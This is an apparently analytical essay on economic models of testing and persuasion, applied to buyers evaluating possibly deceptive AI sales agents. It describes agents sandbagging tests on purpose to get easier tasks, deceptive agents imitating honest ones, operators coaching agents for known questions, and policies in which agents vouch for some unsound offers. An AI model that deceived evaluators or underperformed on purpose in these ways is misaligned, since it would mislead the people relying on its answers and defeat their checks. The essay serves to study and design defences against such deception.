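Bull concludes that withholding the evidence is never worse for the prosecutor and is sometimes better. In the example, the prosecutor can try only suspects with at least an 80% chance of conviction and make a more lenient offer, which 44% of the guilty accept. Bull calculates that this policy raises the prosecutor's payoff from 0.0541 to 0.0578. But the calculation uses the share of all suspects who are guilty, 53%. The officers question only suspects with stronger evidence against them, and 62.5% of those are guilty. At 62.5%, the same policy lowers the payoff from 0.205 to 0.136, so the prosecutor would do better to try everyone who denies the charge, and withholding the evidence is then no better than showing it.

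Innocent suspects face the same expected punishment whether officers show or withhold the evidence, but when officers withhold it, only guilty people confess. Officers who show the evidence first learn nothing more from the suspect's answers, and the same is true of a buyer who shows its record first.

### Letting the answerer see the test

A questioner who has no evidence yet reveals none by announcing a test, and the announcement can even help. In *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games* (Lichtig and Mass, 2024), the informed side can hide proof but can't forge it. Suppose an offer's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and half of sellers have proof of their offer's quality. Sellers without proof can't show that they have none. The buyer sets a price and wants it to match the quality, while sellers want the highest price they can get. The buyer can also run its own test,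 which gives only a pass or a fail.

If the buyer chooses the test after the seller has shown its proof or stayed silent, the buyer will choose the most informative one. With these numbers, that test has a fixed pass mark of 0.41. The buyer then pays 0.17 to silent sellers who fail and 0.66 to silent sellers who pass. Every seller with proof that its quality is between 0.41 and 0.66 knows it will pass, so it hides the proof and gets 0.66.

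The buyer can change that decision by announcing the test first. The seller with a quality of 0.5 will show its proof if silence would bring no more than 0.5 on average, so the buyer needs a test that this seller might fail. But that makes the test less accurate for sellers who have no proof. Lichtig and Mass prove that the best compromise fails middling sellers just often enough to leave them indifferent between showing proof and staying silent. The buyer can do this with a random pass mark. In this example, the mark is about 0.46 half the time, about 0.54 a third of the time, and in between otherwise. Sellers know these odds but not the mark. Those below or above this range know whether they will pass, and those within it show their proof rather than risk failing.

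| Buyer's test | Average squared error in the price |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0572 |
| Chosen after the seller's decision (pass mark 0.41) | 0.0156 |
| Announced first, best fixed pass mark (0.50) | 0.0143 |
| Announced first, random pass mark | 0.0138 |

Announcing the test helps mostly because it binds the buyer, and randomizing adds a small further improvement. The buyer has to be bound because, once a seller has stayed silent, the buyer would rather use the most informative test. Lichtig and Mass see a similar use of uncertainty in bank stress tests, where the Federal Reserve keeps its models confidential.

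They also find that the buyer does even better if it can commit to its prices, overpaying some sellers who show proof and underpaying those who stay silent. Committing to payments added nothing in the similar games that Hart and colleagues studied, but the buyer in those games had no test of its own. Sellers in this model can't lie, so it applies better to documents such as signed test results than to what an agent says in conversation.

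### Randomizing the questions

Randomizing can do far more if the questioner hears a claim before choosing what to check. In *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019), a firm wants to know the total of a programmer's math and coding skills but can test only one of them. If it picks the test in advance, it learns nothing about the other skill. It can instead ask the programmer what share of the total is math, then give the math test with that probability and the coding test otherwise.

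Suppose a candidate has 0.6 in math and 0.2 in coding, so math is 75% of the total. If the candidate reports this share, the firm can infer the total of 0.8 from either score. If the candidate claims that math is 50%, the total will look like 1.2 after a math test and 0.4 after a coding test. The two tests are equally likely, so the average is still 0.8 and the candidate gains nothing by lying. The firm therefore learns both skills from a single test, but it has to keep to the stated probabilities. It cannot fully learn both skills if each skill adds more to the candidate's reward when the other is high.

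Randomizing also protects a questioner whose opponent knows its methods. *Game of Thought* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) turns Twenty Questions into a contest with an adversary who chooses the secret item to make the questioning last as long as possible. Suppose there are three items, and each question asks whether the secret is a particular one of them. If the questioner always starts with the same question, the adversary avoids that item and the game takes two questions. If the questioner picks the first question at random, it finds the item on the first question one time in three, so the average is 5/3 questions whichever item the adversary chose.

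The questioner needn't choose its first question with equal odds. If each question carries a penalty of 3 when the secret is the first item and 2 when it is either of the others, the questioner should start with the first item three times in four. Its worst expected total penalty is then 3.75, compared with 5 under equal odds. A buyer could likewise ask more often about the defects that would hurt it most.

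With many possible items, a full solution takes too long to compute, so Cui and colleagues' program looks only a few questions ahead. At each turn, a language model proposes three questions and works out which remaining items would get a "yes" to each. The program repeats this for the next two turns and estimates how many more questions each outcome would require. It then solves this small game approximately and picks the next question at random, using the probabilities from the solution.

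The researchers tested the method with two older models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5 72B, and compared it with one that picks the most informative question on the assumption that all items are equally likely. With 100 possible diseases, the hardest one took an average of 12.2 questions for GPT-4.1 instead of 13, and 10.5 for Qwen instead of 12. When GPT-4.1 made up its own questions, the hardest disease took 16.8. The gains were larger when the researchers weighted each disease by its severity, with the highest weighted number of questions for GPT-4.1 falling from 110 to 78. In an unweighted test with Qwen, the average number of questions over all diseases was about the same for both methods.

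The adversary in this game must choose the item before the questions start and then answer truthfully, whereas a deceptive agent can lie and adapt. So these results show how randomizing can defeat preparation, such as an operator coaching its agent on a buyer's usual questions, but not that it helps against an agent that can make up a consistent lie after reading the question.

### Predictable, random or hidden?

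Asking every seller the same fixed list of questions keeps the buyer's evidence secret and makes sellers easy to compare, but operators can prepare for it. If the buyer instead draws 50 questions at random from a pool of 5,000, an operator who has prepared false answers to 500 questions in the pool will have covered only about five of the 50. However, the buyer then has to write many more questions, and some honest agents will get harder ones than others.

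The buyer might also try to hide its probes in ordinary work, which helps only while the agent doesn't recognize them as tests. It is usually a mistake for the buyer to hide that it has evidence. In the machine example, 70 of every 100 sellers are deceptive. If sellers don't know that the buyer has a record, all 70 lie, and the buyer catches 35 of them with the record. That leaves 30 sound offers and 35 unsound ones, so the buyer refuses them all and gains nothing. If sellers know that the buyer has a record but not which figure it covers, the deceptive ones admit their defects and the buyer gains 0.3 per seller.

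The buyer should therefore announce that it has evidence without saying what the evidence covers. But a buyer with no evidence would make the same announcement. If only half of the buyers who claim to have evidence are telling the truth, a lie has a 25% chance of exposure instead of 50%, and deterring it takes a deposit worth three times the sale.

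## How should a series of tests be ordered when the liar can adapt?

Suppose the buyer has several tests and can choose each one after seeing the result of the last. If agents didn't adapt, the choice would sometimes be easy. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) studied when one test is better than another for every decision. Test A is more informative than test B if the buyer could reproduce B by adding noise to A's result. For example, suppose 90% of honest agents and 30% of deceptive ones pass test A. If the buyer uses A's result half the time and a coin toss otherwise, this creates a test B that 70% of honest agents and 40% of deceptive ones pass. The buyer can't do better with B than with A, because a buyer who has A can always add the coin toss.

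The same reasoning applies to a series of tests. Wherever a plan calls for B, the buyer can run A instead, toss the coin and continue with the plan. So if one test is more informative than all the others, the buyer loses nothing by using it every time, whatever the earlier results were.

Many pairs of tests have no such ranking. For example, half of honest agents and no deceptive ones might pass one test, while all honest agents and half of deceptive ones pass another. Passing the first test proves that an agent is honest, and failing the second proves that it is deceptive. Adding noise to either test won't produce the other, so the best choice depends on what the buyer already believes, even if agents don't adapt.

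### Failing on purpose

Deb and Stewart (2018), in *Optimal adaptive testing*, ask what happens to Blackwell's result when the agent cares about the outcome. A tester sets a fixed number of tasks, choosing each based on the earlier results, then accepts or refuses the agent. Like the buyer, the tester gets 1 for accepting a good type, −1 for accepting a bad one and 0 for refusing. Each type has a maximum chance of success on each task, but an agent can fail on purpose, which doesn't in itself reduce its payoff. The tester announces its whole plan in advance, and every agent wants to be accepted.

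The copying argument doesn't apply here, because a weak agent can't match a strong one's results. However, a strong agent can do worse on purpose, which limits what the tester can reward. Suppose 30% of agents are good and succeed at a task half the time, 20% are good and succeed 20% of the time, and the other 50% are bad and succeed 40% of the time. If every agent tried to succeed, the tester would gain 0.01 per agent by accepting those who failed. But once the tester announces this rule, every agent fails on purpose and the tester gains nothing. Accepting those who succeed would lose 0.01 per agent. The tester does better with a less informative task at which the three types succeed 35%, 50% and 40% of the time, respectively, because accepting those who succeed at that task gains 0.005 per agent.

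Deb and Stewart prove that if no bad type outperforms a good type on any task, and one task is more informative than the rest, the tester should still use that task every time. The agent's best plan is then to try its hardest throughout, and the tester accepts it if it succeeds often enough. Deb and Stewart also prove a partial converse, that for any task on which some bad type outperforms some good type, there are a less informative task and a set of starting beliefs for which using only the more informative one is a mistake.

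If no task is the most informative, order can matter even when the good type is best at everything. In one of Deb and Stewart's examples the tester has three rounds and two kinds of task, and wants to accept only the first of three types. The labels here are added for clarity:

| Type | Share of agents | Success on the easy task | Success on the hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 40% | 100% | 90% |
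| Competent | 10% | 85% | 80% |
| Weak | 50% | 80% | 0% |

If every agent tried its hardest, the tester would do best to start with the hard task, which a weak agent never completes. An agent that succeeds must then complete two easy tasks, while one that fails gets another hard task. If that agent succeeds on its second attempt, it must complete one easy task. If it fails again, it must complete a third hard task.

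A competent agent can take advantage of this plan by failing the first task on purpose. If it succeeds on that task, it must then complete two easy tasks, and its chance of passing is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. If it fails, its chance is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 84%. Failing on purpose lowers the tester's gain from 0.325 to 0.316 per agent.

The remedy is to start with the easy task and refuse any agent that fails it. An agent that passes gets a hard task next. Its third task is easy if it completes the hard one and hard if it doesn't, and it must complete the third task to be accepted. Failing the first task on purpose now means certain refusal, and failing the second on purpose lowers a competent agent's chance of acceptance from 85% to 80%. Every agent therefore tries, and the tester again gains 0.325 to three decimal places, though this is slightly less than the old order would yield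 if agents always tried.

The tester can also benefit when a good type fails on purpose. In another example, experts always succeed at the first task, so the tester follows a success with tasks that suit experts. Another good type succeeds at the first task only 20% of the time when it tries. It would be accepted 16% of the time after a success and 28% of the time after a failure, so it fails on purpose to get the tasks that suit it. As a result, the tester accepts more good agents.

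All these examples need at least three types. If there is only one honest type and one deceptive type, and the honest type is at least as likely to succeed at every task, the best plan against agents that always try is also the best plan against agents that may not try. A buyer therefore has to worry about this kind of steering when deceptive agents differ from one another, for example when one is a nearly sound product and another is worthless.

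Deb and Stewart's tester commits to its plan, but when one task is the most informative and no bad type outperforms a good one, the same plan is an equilibrium without commitment. In other cases commitment matters. For example, one optimal plan rejects agents that succeed at the first task and fail the second, to discourage all but the most able type from trying at the start. Only that type ends up with this record, so a tester free to change its mind would accept those agents. The other types would anticipate this and try at the start too, and the plan would no longer sort them.

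### Two tests that an agent can fake

*Multi-dimensional Test Design* (Qiu and Shan, 2025) models an agent that must meet two requirements and a tester whose first priority is never to accept an agent that fails either one. Before each test, the agent can misrepresent itself at a cost that grows with the size of the misrepresentation. For instance, a bank could buy liquid assets before a liquidity check and get rid of them before a check on its borrowing.

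Qiu and Shan find that a tester with two tests does best by giving them in a fixed order that the agent knows, provided the tests are stricter than the real requirements. Running both tests at once, or in a secret random order, makes faking harder. But under any procedure, the tester has to be strict enough that no unqualified agent finds faking worthwhile. Some agents that only just qualify must then exaggerate to pass, and a fixed order makes this easier for them. If the agent can first choose between two suitably designed sequences, the tester can accept every qualified agent and no others.

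The conclusion changes if the agent can improve itself instead of faking. The tester should then give both tests at the same time and apply the real requirements in each, so that the agent can pass only by meeting both. The right procedure for a buyer of AI services depends on whether operators respond to a test by fixing the product or by coaching the agent.

### How intensive can a test be?

In Qiu and Shan's model, the tester fixes the whole procedure beforehand. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies a tester who can't commit to future tests and decides at every moment whether to accept the agent, reject it or keep testing. The agent sees each test as the tester chooses it, and a deceptive agent then decides whether imitating an honest one is worth it.

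Their numerical example fits the running example with a few additions. Testing costs the buyer 0.25 per unit of time, and imitation costs a deceptive seller c = 1.6 per unit of time. A seller gains 1 if the buyer accepts and loses 1 if the buyer refuses, perhaps by forfeiting a fee. Both sides discount the future at a rate of 1, so a payoff one unit of time away is worth about 37% of the same payoff now.

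A test has two settings, a pass rate x and a fail rate y. It produces passes at rate x when the seller is honest, or is deceptive and imitating an honest one. It produces fails at rate y when the seller is deceptive and not imitating. An honest seller never fails, and a deceptive one can't pass without imitating. A pass ends the testing with acceptance, and a fail ends it with refusal. A rate of 0.8 means a result takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 units of time on average.

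Let V be what a deceptive seller expects if the testing continues, and consider a very short time t. Imitating for that long costs ct. It creates a chance xt of a pass, which would be worth 1 − V more than continuing. It also removes a chance yt of a fail, which would cost the seller V + 1. The seller therefore won't imitate as long as

x(1 − V) + y(V + 1) ≤ c

This inequality caps the intensity of the test. If the buyer exceeds the cap, deceptive sellers find it worthwhile to imitate honest ones, both types produce the same results, and the buyer learns nothing from the test.

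When the two rates both equal x, V drops out of the inequality, leaving 2x ≤ c. With c = 1.6, the buyer can run a balanced test with both rates at 0.8. A deceptive seller then expects to lose 1 after an average wait of 1.25. Discounted to today, that loss has an expected value of V = −0.8/1.8, or about −0.44.

### Tests that confirm and tests that expose

The buyer can also put all of its capacity into a confirming test, which can only produce passes, or an exposing test, which can only produce fails. When V is −0.44, a pass would improve a deceptive seller's position by 1.44, so a confirming test can have a rate of up to 1.6/1.44, or 1.11. A fail would worsen the seller's position by only 0.56, so an exposing test can have a rate of up to 2.88. In general, the buyer can search more intensively for fails when a deceptive seller already expects to do badly, because the seller then has little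 to lose by failing. When the seller expects to do well, it has little to gain from a pass, so the buyer can search more intensively for passes.

The buyer also has to consider what a result is worth. Confirming a sound offer brings forward a gain of 1, which is worth 1 per unit of time at this discount rate, and saves the testing cost of 0.25. Exposing an unsound one only saves the 0.25, since refusing is worth nothing to the buyer. If the buyer's belief that the offer is sound is μ, the two kinds of test are equally good when

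μ × 1.11 × 1.25 = (1 − μ) × 2.88 × 0.25

which gives μ = 0.34. Solving Cetemen and Dilmé's equations on either side of this point gives the buyer's full plan:

| Belief that the offer is sound | What the buyer does | Belief if no result arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.31 | Refuses | – |
| 0.31 to 0.34 | Exposing test, at a rate of 3.2 falling to 2.9 | Rises |
| 0.34 | Balanced test, at a rate of 0.8 for each result | Stays the same |
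| 0.34 to 0.58 | Confirming test, at a rate of 1.33 falling to 1.11 | Falls |
| Above 0.58 | Accepts | – |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. An honest seller would probably pass a confirming test eventually, so the buyer grows more suspicious as the test continues without a pass, whereas the buyer grows less suspicious as an exposing test continues without a fail. In both cases the buyer's belief moves toward 0.34 and stays there while the buyer runs the balanced test until a result arrives.

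Suppose half of 100 sellers have sound offers. The buyer starts with a confirming test. After about 0.55 units of time, 24 of the 50 honest sellers have passed, leaving 26 honest and 50 deceptive ones, so the buyer's belief that a remaining seller is honest is 26/76, or 0.34. The buyer then switches to the balanced test, which eventually passes the remaining honest sellers and fails the deceptive ones. The buyer waits an average of about 1.05 units of time for an honest seller and 1.8 for a deceptive one. After testing costs and discounting, the buyer gains about 0.10 per seller, whereas accepting or refusing everyone would gain nothing.

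When the buyer starts below 0.34 and uses an exposing test, deceptive sellers get their results sooner and honest sellers wait longer. Which type waits longer therefore depends on the test.

In the running example, only 30% of offers are sound, just below the lower cutoff of 31%, so the buyer refuses every seller without testing. If testing cost 0.20 instead of 0.25, the buyer would gain about 0.02 per seller by testing.

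### Why the buyer doesn't give up halfway

A buyer running a confirming test never refuses just because no pass has arrived. Suppose it planned to refuse once its belief fell far enough. Near that point, a deceptive seller would expect almost certain refusal, so it would lose almost nothing more by failing. The buyer could then run an extremely intensive exposing test without prompting imitation, and it would rather do that than refuse on suspicion alone. For a similar reason, an exposing test never ends in acceptance just because no fail has arrived. Near acceptance, a deceptive seller has little to gain from a pass, so the buyer can run an intensive confirming test.

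Cetemen and Dilmé use a model by Yeon-Koo Che and Konrad Mierendorff to compare this with a buyer whose sellers can't imitate anyone. Suppose that buyer can divide a total rate of 4 between passes and fails, which is more than the adaptive seller ever allows. The buyer then tests at any belief from 0.06 to 0.79 and reverses the order of the tests, using confirming tests up to about 0.77 and exposing tests above that.

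When 30% of offers are sound, the buyer runs a confirming test until its belief that an offer is sound falls to 0.06, then refuses the remaining sellers. This wrongly turns away about 16% of honest sellers, but the buyer gains about 0.14 per seller. When sellers can imitate at a cost of 1.6, the same buyer gains nothing. No seller imitates in either case, so the loss comes entirely from the threat of imitation.

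### What happens as imitation gets cheaper

A lower cost of imitation tightens the cap on every test. Results then take longer to arrive, while testing costs the buyer as much as before. With the other numbers unchanged, the equations give:

| Cost of imitation, c | Rate of each result in the balanced test | Beliefs at which the buyer tests | Tests used | Buyer's gain at a belief of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
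| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.19 to 0.61 | Exposing, confirming and balanced | 0.14 |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.31 to 0.58 | Exposing, confirming and balanced | 0.10 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.42 to 0.54 | Confirming and balanced | 0.05 |
| 1.0 or less | – | None | None | 0 |

At a cost of 2, testing is worthwhile for the buyer with a starting belief of 0.30, who begins with an exposing test and gains about 0.03 per seller. At costs between 1 and 1.5, the buyer uses no exposing tests, because they would have to be so weak that they would save too little to justify the wait. At a cost of 1 or less, the buyer accepts or refuses immediately, based on its starting belief.

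The cutoff of 1 comes from the balanced test, each of whose rates is c/2. At a belief of 0.5, the test produces passes at an overall rate of c/4. Each pass is worth 1 to the buyer, and running the test costs 0.25 per unit of time, so the test is worth running only if c is more than 1. With these payoffs, imitation must cost the seller more than four times what testing costs the buyer. If testing cost 0.5 or more per unit of time, the buyer would never use a purely confirming test, because waiting for good news would cost too much.

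This is discouraging for anyone testing an AI agent whose false answers cost a fraction of a cent. Cheap, automated testing would lower the cutoff but wouldn't produce results sooner. Suppose testing cost the buyer 0.001 per unit of time and imitation cost the seller 0.02. Testing would be worthwhile, but a confirming test could run at a rate of only about 0.02, so an honest seller would wait an average of about 50 units of time for a pass. By then, discounting would have made the deal almost worthless. At a belief of 0.5, the buyer would gain less than 0.01.

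Useful work during the test can make up for some of this. Cetemen and Dilmé extend the model to a trial period in which the agent also produces something of value. If trial work from either type of seller were worth 0.1 per unit of time, the buyer's net cost would fall from 0.25 to 0.15, and testing would be worthwhile whenever c was above 0.6. A buyer can therefore test for longer by using tasks it needs done anyway, as long as it also learns something about the seller from the results.

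In another extension, the buyer and the seller have different discount rates. Their patience affects which kind of test the buyer uses, but not the cutoff. An impatient buyer prefers confirming tests, because a pass brings its gain sooner. A very patient seller barely discounts an eventual refusal, so it already expects to do badly and has little more to lose by failing. The buyer can then run very intensive exposing tests, and eventually uses only those and the balanced test. An operator with a large, long-lived business might be closer to this patient seller than someone desperate for a quick sale.

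### Committing to the whole testing plan

So far the buyer could stop testing at any time. In Cetemen and Dilmé's comparison case, it can commit at the start to every future test and decision. The buyer with an inspection record gained from committing to an acceptance rate because it could then turn away sellers it knew to be sound. Here the buyer gains by committing to continue a test it would later prefer to end.

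If half of the offers are sound and c is 1.6, the best plan is to run a confirming test forever and never refuse anyone. A deceptive seller that waits quietly then expects 0 instead of being refused, so it has less reason to imitate. This raises the cap on the confirming test to 1.6, up from 1.11 at the point where the buyer used to switch tests. Honest sellers pass sooner, and the buyer gains about 0.13 per seller instead of 0.10, even though it keeps paying to test every deceptive seller.

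The plan fails if the buyer can't commit to it. If no pass arrives, the buyer becomes nearly certain that the seller is deceptive and wants to refuse it. Deceptive sellers foresee this, so a pass becomes more valuable to them, and a confirming test at a rate of 1.6 then gives them a reason to imitate.

Commitment matters most when imitation is easy. At c = 1, an uncommitted buyer gains nothing from testing, but a buyer who commits to the same kind of plan gains about 0.06 per seller when half of the offers are sound. The plan remains worthwhile until c falls to about 0.67.

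The best plan is different for the buyer with 30% sound offers. With c at 1.6 and a highest feasible rate of 4, that buyer should search for fails at the full rate and for passes at a rate of 0.44, the most the cap then allows. Most deceptive sellers fail quickly, so the buyer soon becomes confident that any seller still waiting is honest. It still has to wait for a pass before accepting, because otherwise deceptive sellers would imitate honest ones for a short time and be accepted. This plan gains only about 0.005 per seller because honest sellers have to wait so long.

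A human manager would struggle to keep either promise, though a published program might manage it.

### What the results depend on

Even the buyer without commitment must accept after a pass and refuse after a fail, as an employment contract might require after a formal assessment. Suppose it could ignore a pass, and ran a confirming test above the cap. If deceptive sellers imitated, the buyer would learn nothing from a pass and wouldn't change its decision, so they would gain nothing by imitating. If they didn't imitate, a pass would prove honesty and the buyer would accept, so imitation would be worthwhile. Neither pattern is stable, so the two sides may have to randomize. Cetemen and Dilmé report that their equilibria survive this change for some costs and payoffs, but that for others the equilibrium involves randomizing.

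The uniqueness proof covers only a restricted class of equilibria. In this class, the buyer's choice depends only on its current belief, and deceptive sellers never imitate honest ones during the tests that the buyer actually runs. The buyer must also choose the best test at each moment, but its plan doesn't have to be at least as good as every possible sequence of future tests. Outside this class, there may be equilibria in which the buyer holds the same belief about two sellers but treats them differently because of how it reached that belief, or in which some imitation occurs.

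The tests in the main model are also never wrong about a seller that isn't imitating. Cetemen and Dilmé show that the buyer wouldn't choose to add errors, since these would end some tests at random without making imitation less attractive. Their result doesn't cover errors the buyer can't avoid, such as an honest agent failing because of an ordinary bug.

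## What if the answerer's operator chooses its policy in advance?

So far, the answerer's side has chosen its answers after learning whether it had something to hide. An operator can also choose a policy before learning this. Suppose one operator runs the agents for every seller in the running example and earns 1 each time a buyer accepts. Before any offers come in, it publishes a policy for how its agents will answer, which it can't change later. The buyer knows the policy but not which offers have defects.

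If the operator commits its agents to always telling the truth, they vouch for the 30 sound offers in every 100 and admit the defects in the other 70. The operator and the buyer each earn 0.3 per offer. Without commitment, the operator would earn nothing, because the buyer would refuse every offer. But a different policy earns the operator 0.6 per offer, twice as much as telling the truth.

### Vouching for some of the unsound offers

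Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, find the best policy for a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and faces a judge who wants the right verdict. Their numbers match the running example, with 30% of defendants guilty and a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must by law report the full result. His best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

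In the running example, the agents vouch for every sound offer and for three in seven of the unsound ones, and admit the defect in the rest. Out of 100 offers, they vouch for 30 sound and 30 unsound ones. The buyer's belief after "none" is exactly 0.5, so accepting is as good as refusing, and we can suppose it accepts. (If the operator doesn't want to rely on a tie, its agents can vouch for 42% of unsound offers instead of 43%.)

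| Unsound offers the agents vouch for | Offers the buyer accepts | Operator's gain per offer | Buyer's gain per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One in five | 44% | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Three in seven | 60% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Half | None | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the two gains add up to 0.6, because selling an unsound offer only moves 1 from the buyer to the operator. The operator takes as much as it can without making the buyer walk away.

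No policy can get the buyer to accept more than 60% of offers. The buyer accepts only when its belief is at least 0.5, and its beliefs after the various answers must average to its starting belief of 0.30. If it accepted more than 60% of the time, that average would exceed 0.30.

Commitment makes the answers informative because it stops an agent with an unsound offer from always copying the answer of an agent with a sound one. The agent with the unsound offer would always prefer to say "none", but the policy forces it to admit the defect four times in seven. Each admission loses a sale that a lie might have won, yet without the admissions no buyer would believe the other answers. But the operator keeps the whole benefit because it chooses how informative the answers are.

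A longer conversation doesn't change this. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009), in an earlier version of *Bayesian Persuasion*, show that a sender gains no more from many rounds of messages before the decision than from a single message. But the operator's policy has to fix once, for each unsound offer, whether the agent will vouch for it. If the agent randomized again each time the buyer repeated the question, an unsound offer would get through five rounds only 1.4% of the time.

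Having more to lose doesn't help the buyer either. If the buyer lost 4 instead of 1 by accepting an unsound offer, it would accept only when it believed the offer was sound with probability at least 0.8. The operator's agents would then vouch for just 11% of unsound offers, and the buyer would still gain nothing.

Hiding the buyer's threshold from the operator does help. Suppose half of buyers accept at 0.5 and half at 0.8, and the operator can't tell which is which. Aiming at 0.5 would sell 60% of offers to half of the buyers, or 30% overall. Aiming at 0.8 would sell 37.5% of offers to all buyers, so the operator aims at 0.8, and buyers with the lower threshold gain 0.225 per offer. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that their result about leaving the receiver indifferent can fail when the receiver has private information.

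### Agents that can't toss a coin

The best policy randomizes, treating identical unsound offers differently. Kamenica and Lin (2025), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, prove that with finitely many possible facts and decisions, and for almost all preferences, commitment is valuable to the sender if and only if a committed sender gains by randomizing.

To prove one half of the result, suppose the sender's best policy involves no randomization, so that each fact always leads to the same message. Except in rare cases, the receiver then strictly prefers its decision after every message, so a small enough change in the policy wouldn't alter those decisions. If the sender would rather have sent one of the other messages for some fact, it could gain by committing to send that message occasionally, so the original policy wasn't the best. The sender must therefore already prefer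 the prescribed message for every fact, and would send it without any commitment.

Commitment can help an agent even if it must answer deterministically. Kamenica and Lin consider a prosecutor who can commit but may not randomize. His best choice is to reveal everything, which gets him convictions 30% of the time instead of never. In the running example, an operator that cannot randomize has two useful choices, vouching for all unsound offers or for none. It chooses none, and the buyer gains the full 0.3.

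That protection is fragile, because real offers differ in more than one way. Suppose that out of 100 offers, 29 have a cracked bearing and 41 a worn motor, and both defects are equally bad for the buyer. The agents can vouch for all sound offers and all cracked bearings, and always admit to worn motors. They never randomize, yet the buyer accepts 59 offers and gains only 0.01 per offer. Without commitment, the operator would sell nothing. With commitment, it sells 59% of offers, or 60% if the agents also randomize. Kamenica and Lin show that the values of commitment and randomization can differ this much in general, even though if one is zero, so is the other.

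If the defects were all alike, the agent could use an irrelevant detail, such as the last digits of a serial number, in place of a coin. Similarly, Kamenica and Lin show that a school that benefits from committing to a grading policy prefers to grade unfairly, meaning that it gives different grades to some students who are alike in everything relevant. A buyer who wants protection therefore needs a stronger rule than a ban on randomizing, one that requires the agent to give the same answer about any two offers that are equally good for the buyer.

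### When the commitment holds only some of the time

Operators can't always fully commit to a policy, and a buyer may suspect that the operator has replaced the published one. Suppose the published policy is in force with probability ρ, and otherwise the agents vouch for everything. Even if the published policy is completely truthful, the agents then vouch for 30 sound offers and an average of 70(1 − ρ) unsound ones. The buyer accepts only if ρ is at least 4/7, or about 57%, so publishing a policy achieves nothing when ρ is lower.

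If ρ is above 57%, the operator can again sell 60% of offers by publishing a more honest policy than it would choose if the policy were always in force. For example, if ρ is 0.8, it publishes a policy of vouching for two in seven unsound offers. Its agents also lie when the policy isn't in force, so overall they vouch for three in seven.

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested a model of this kind in the laboratory. In each round, a computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the ball's color correctly, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red. Before seeing the ball, the sender chose how often to send each message ("red", "blue" or a blank) for each color, and the receiver saw this plan. The sender then saw the ball and could secretly revise the plan. The message came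 from the original plan with a known probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, and otherwise from the revision.

Senders could lie in half of the sessions, and in the other half could only withhold information by sending a blank. The 384 participants, all New York University undergraduates, each played 25 rounds with changing partners under one set of conditions, and the analysis used the last ten rounds. Fréchette and colleagues measured how much information senders gave by the correlation between the ball's color and the guess someone using Bayes' rule perfectly would have made. A correlation of 1 means the messages revealed the color, and 0 means they were useless.

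| Chance that the original plan applies | Senders can lie: predicted | Senders can lie: observed | Senders can only withhold: predicted | Senders can only withhold: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment led senders to reveal more when they could lie and less when they could only withhold, as the theory predicts. A sender who can neither lie nor commit reveals the truth, because the receiver takes a blank as a sign of a blue ball. With commitment, the sender can promise to send blanks for some red balls too, so a blank no longer reliably indicates a blue ball and some blue balls stay hidden. A buyer who relies on documents that can't be forged therefore has reason to prefer an operator with no binding policy on what to withhold.

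Senders went back on their plans when they could. Among those who could lie and whose plans applied 80% of the time, the original plans had a correlation of 0.43, while the secret revisions had a correlation of 0.02. Receivers allowed for this, and their guesses hardly depended on what the original plan implied when senders could lie and that plan applied only 20% of the time.

Many senders wasted their power to commit. In the same 80% condition, 30% of the strategies were close to announcing "red" for every ball, while 46% were close to the predicted strategy. Announcing "red" every time persuades nobody, and it is what a sender without commitment would do. Fréchette and colleagues call this mistake commitment blindness. An operator that can try out policies on thousands of buyers is less likely to keep making it.

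The receivers didn't apply Bayes' rule perfectly either. In a supplement, Fréchette and colleagues report a simpler version with full commitment and only two messages, in which receivers guessed red only 57% of the time when the evidence made red at least as likely as blue. Leaving such receivers barely indifferent is a poor plan. In the main experiment with full commitment and lying allowed, the plan that would have earned senders the most had a correlation of about 0.60, compared with the 0.50 that is optimal in theory. An operator facing hesitant buyers may likewise earn more by being somewhat more honest, and the buyers would then gain something from its answers.

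### Publishing one test and hiding others

An operator may be able to commit to one test but not to running no others. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) points out that drug companies are in this position. They must register some clinical trials in advance and report the results. They can also run further trials after a drug's approval and withhold bad results, although the law requires them to report those too. An operator could publish the results of an agreed benchmark, run more tests in private, and show the buyer only the good results.

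In the model, the sender publicly chooses a first experiment, and everyone sees its result. The sender can then run more experiments in secret, up to a limit only the sender knows. The sender can choose which of those results to disclose but cannot falsify them.

If the receiver also knew the limit, secrecy would do no harm. A sender limited to ten extra experiments could run ten pointless ones and publish them all, proving that it had hidden nothing.

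When the receiver doesn't know the limit, the outcome depends on whether the sender still has something to gain after its best first experiment. The prosecutor has nothing more to gain, because an incriminated defendant is already certain to be convicted and no further evidence can convict one whom the investigation has cleared. Dai and colleagues show that in such cases there is an equilibrium where the sender does as well as under full commitment, however many secret experiments might be possible. The operator in the running example can therefore still sell 60% of offers.

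This changes if the buyer can also place a trial order, which is worth 2 to the operator, while a full order is worth 3. Suppose the buyer places a trial order if its belief that the offer is sound is at least 1/3, and a full order if it is at least 2/3. If 30 of every 100 offers are sound, the operator's best public test passes all 30 sound offers and 60 of the 70 unsound ones. An offer that passes has a 1/3 chance of being sound, so the buyer places a trial order for 90% of offers and the operator earns an average of 1.8 per offer.

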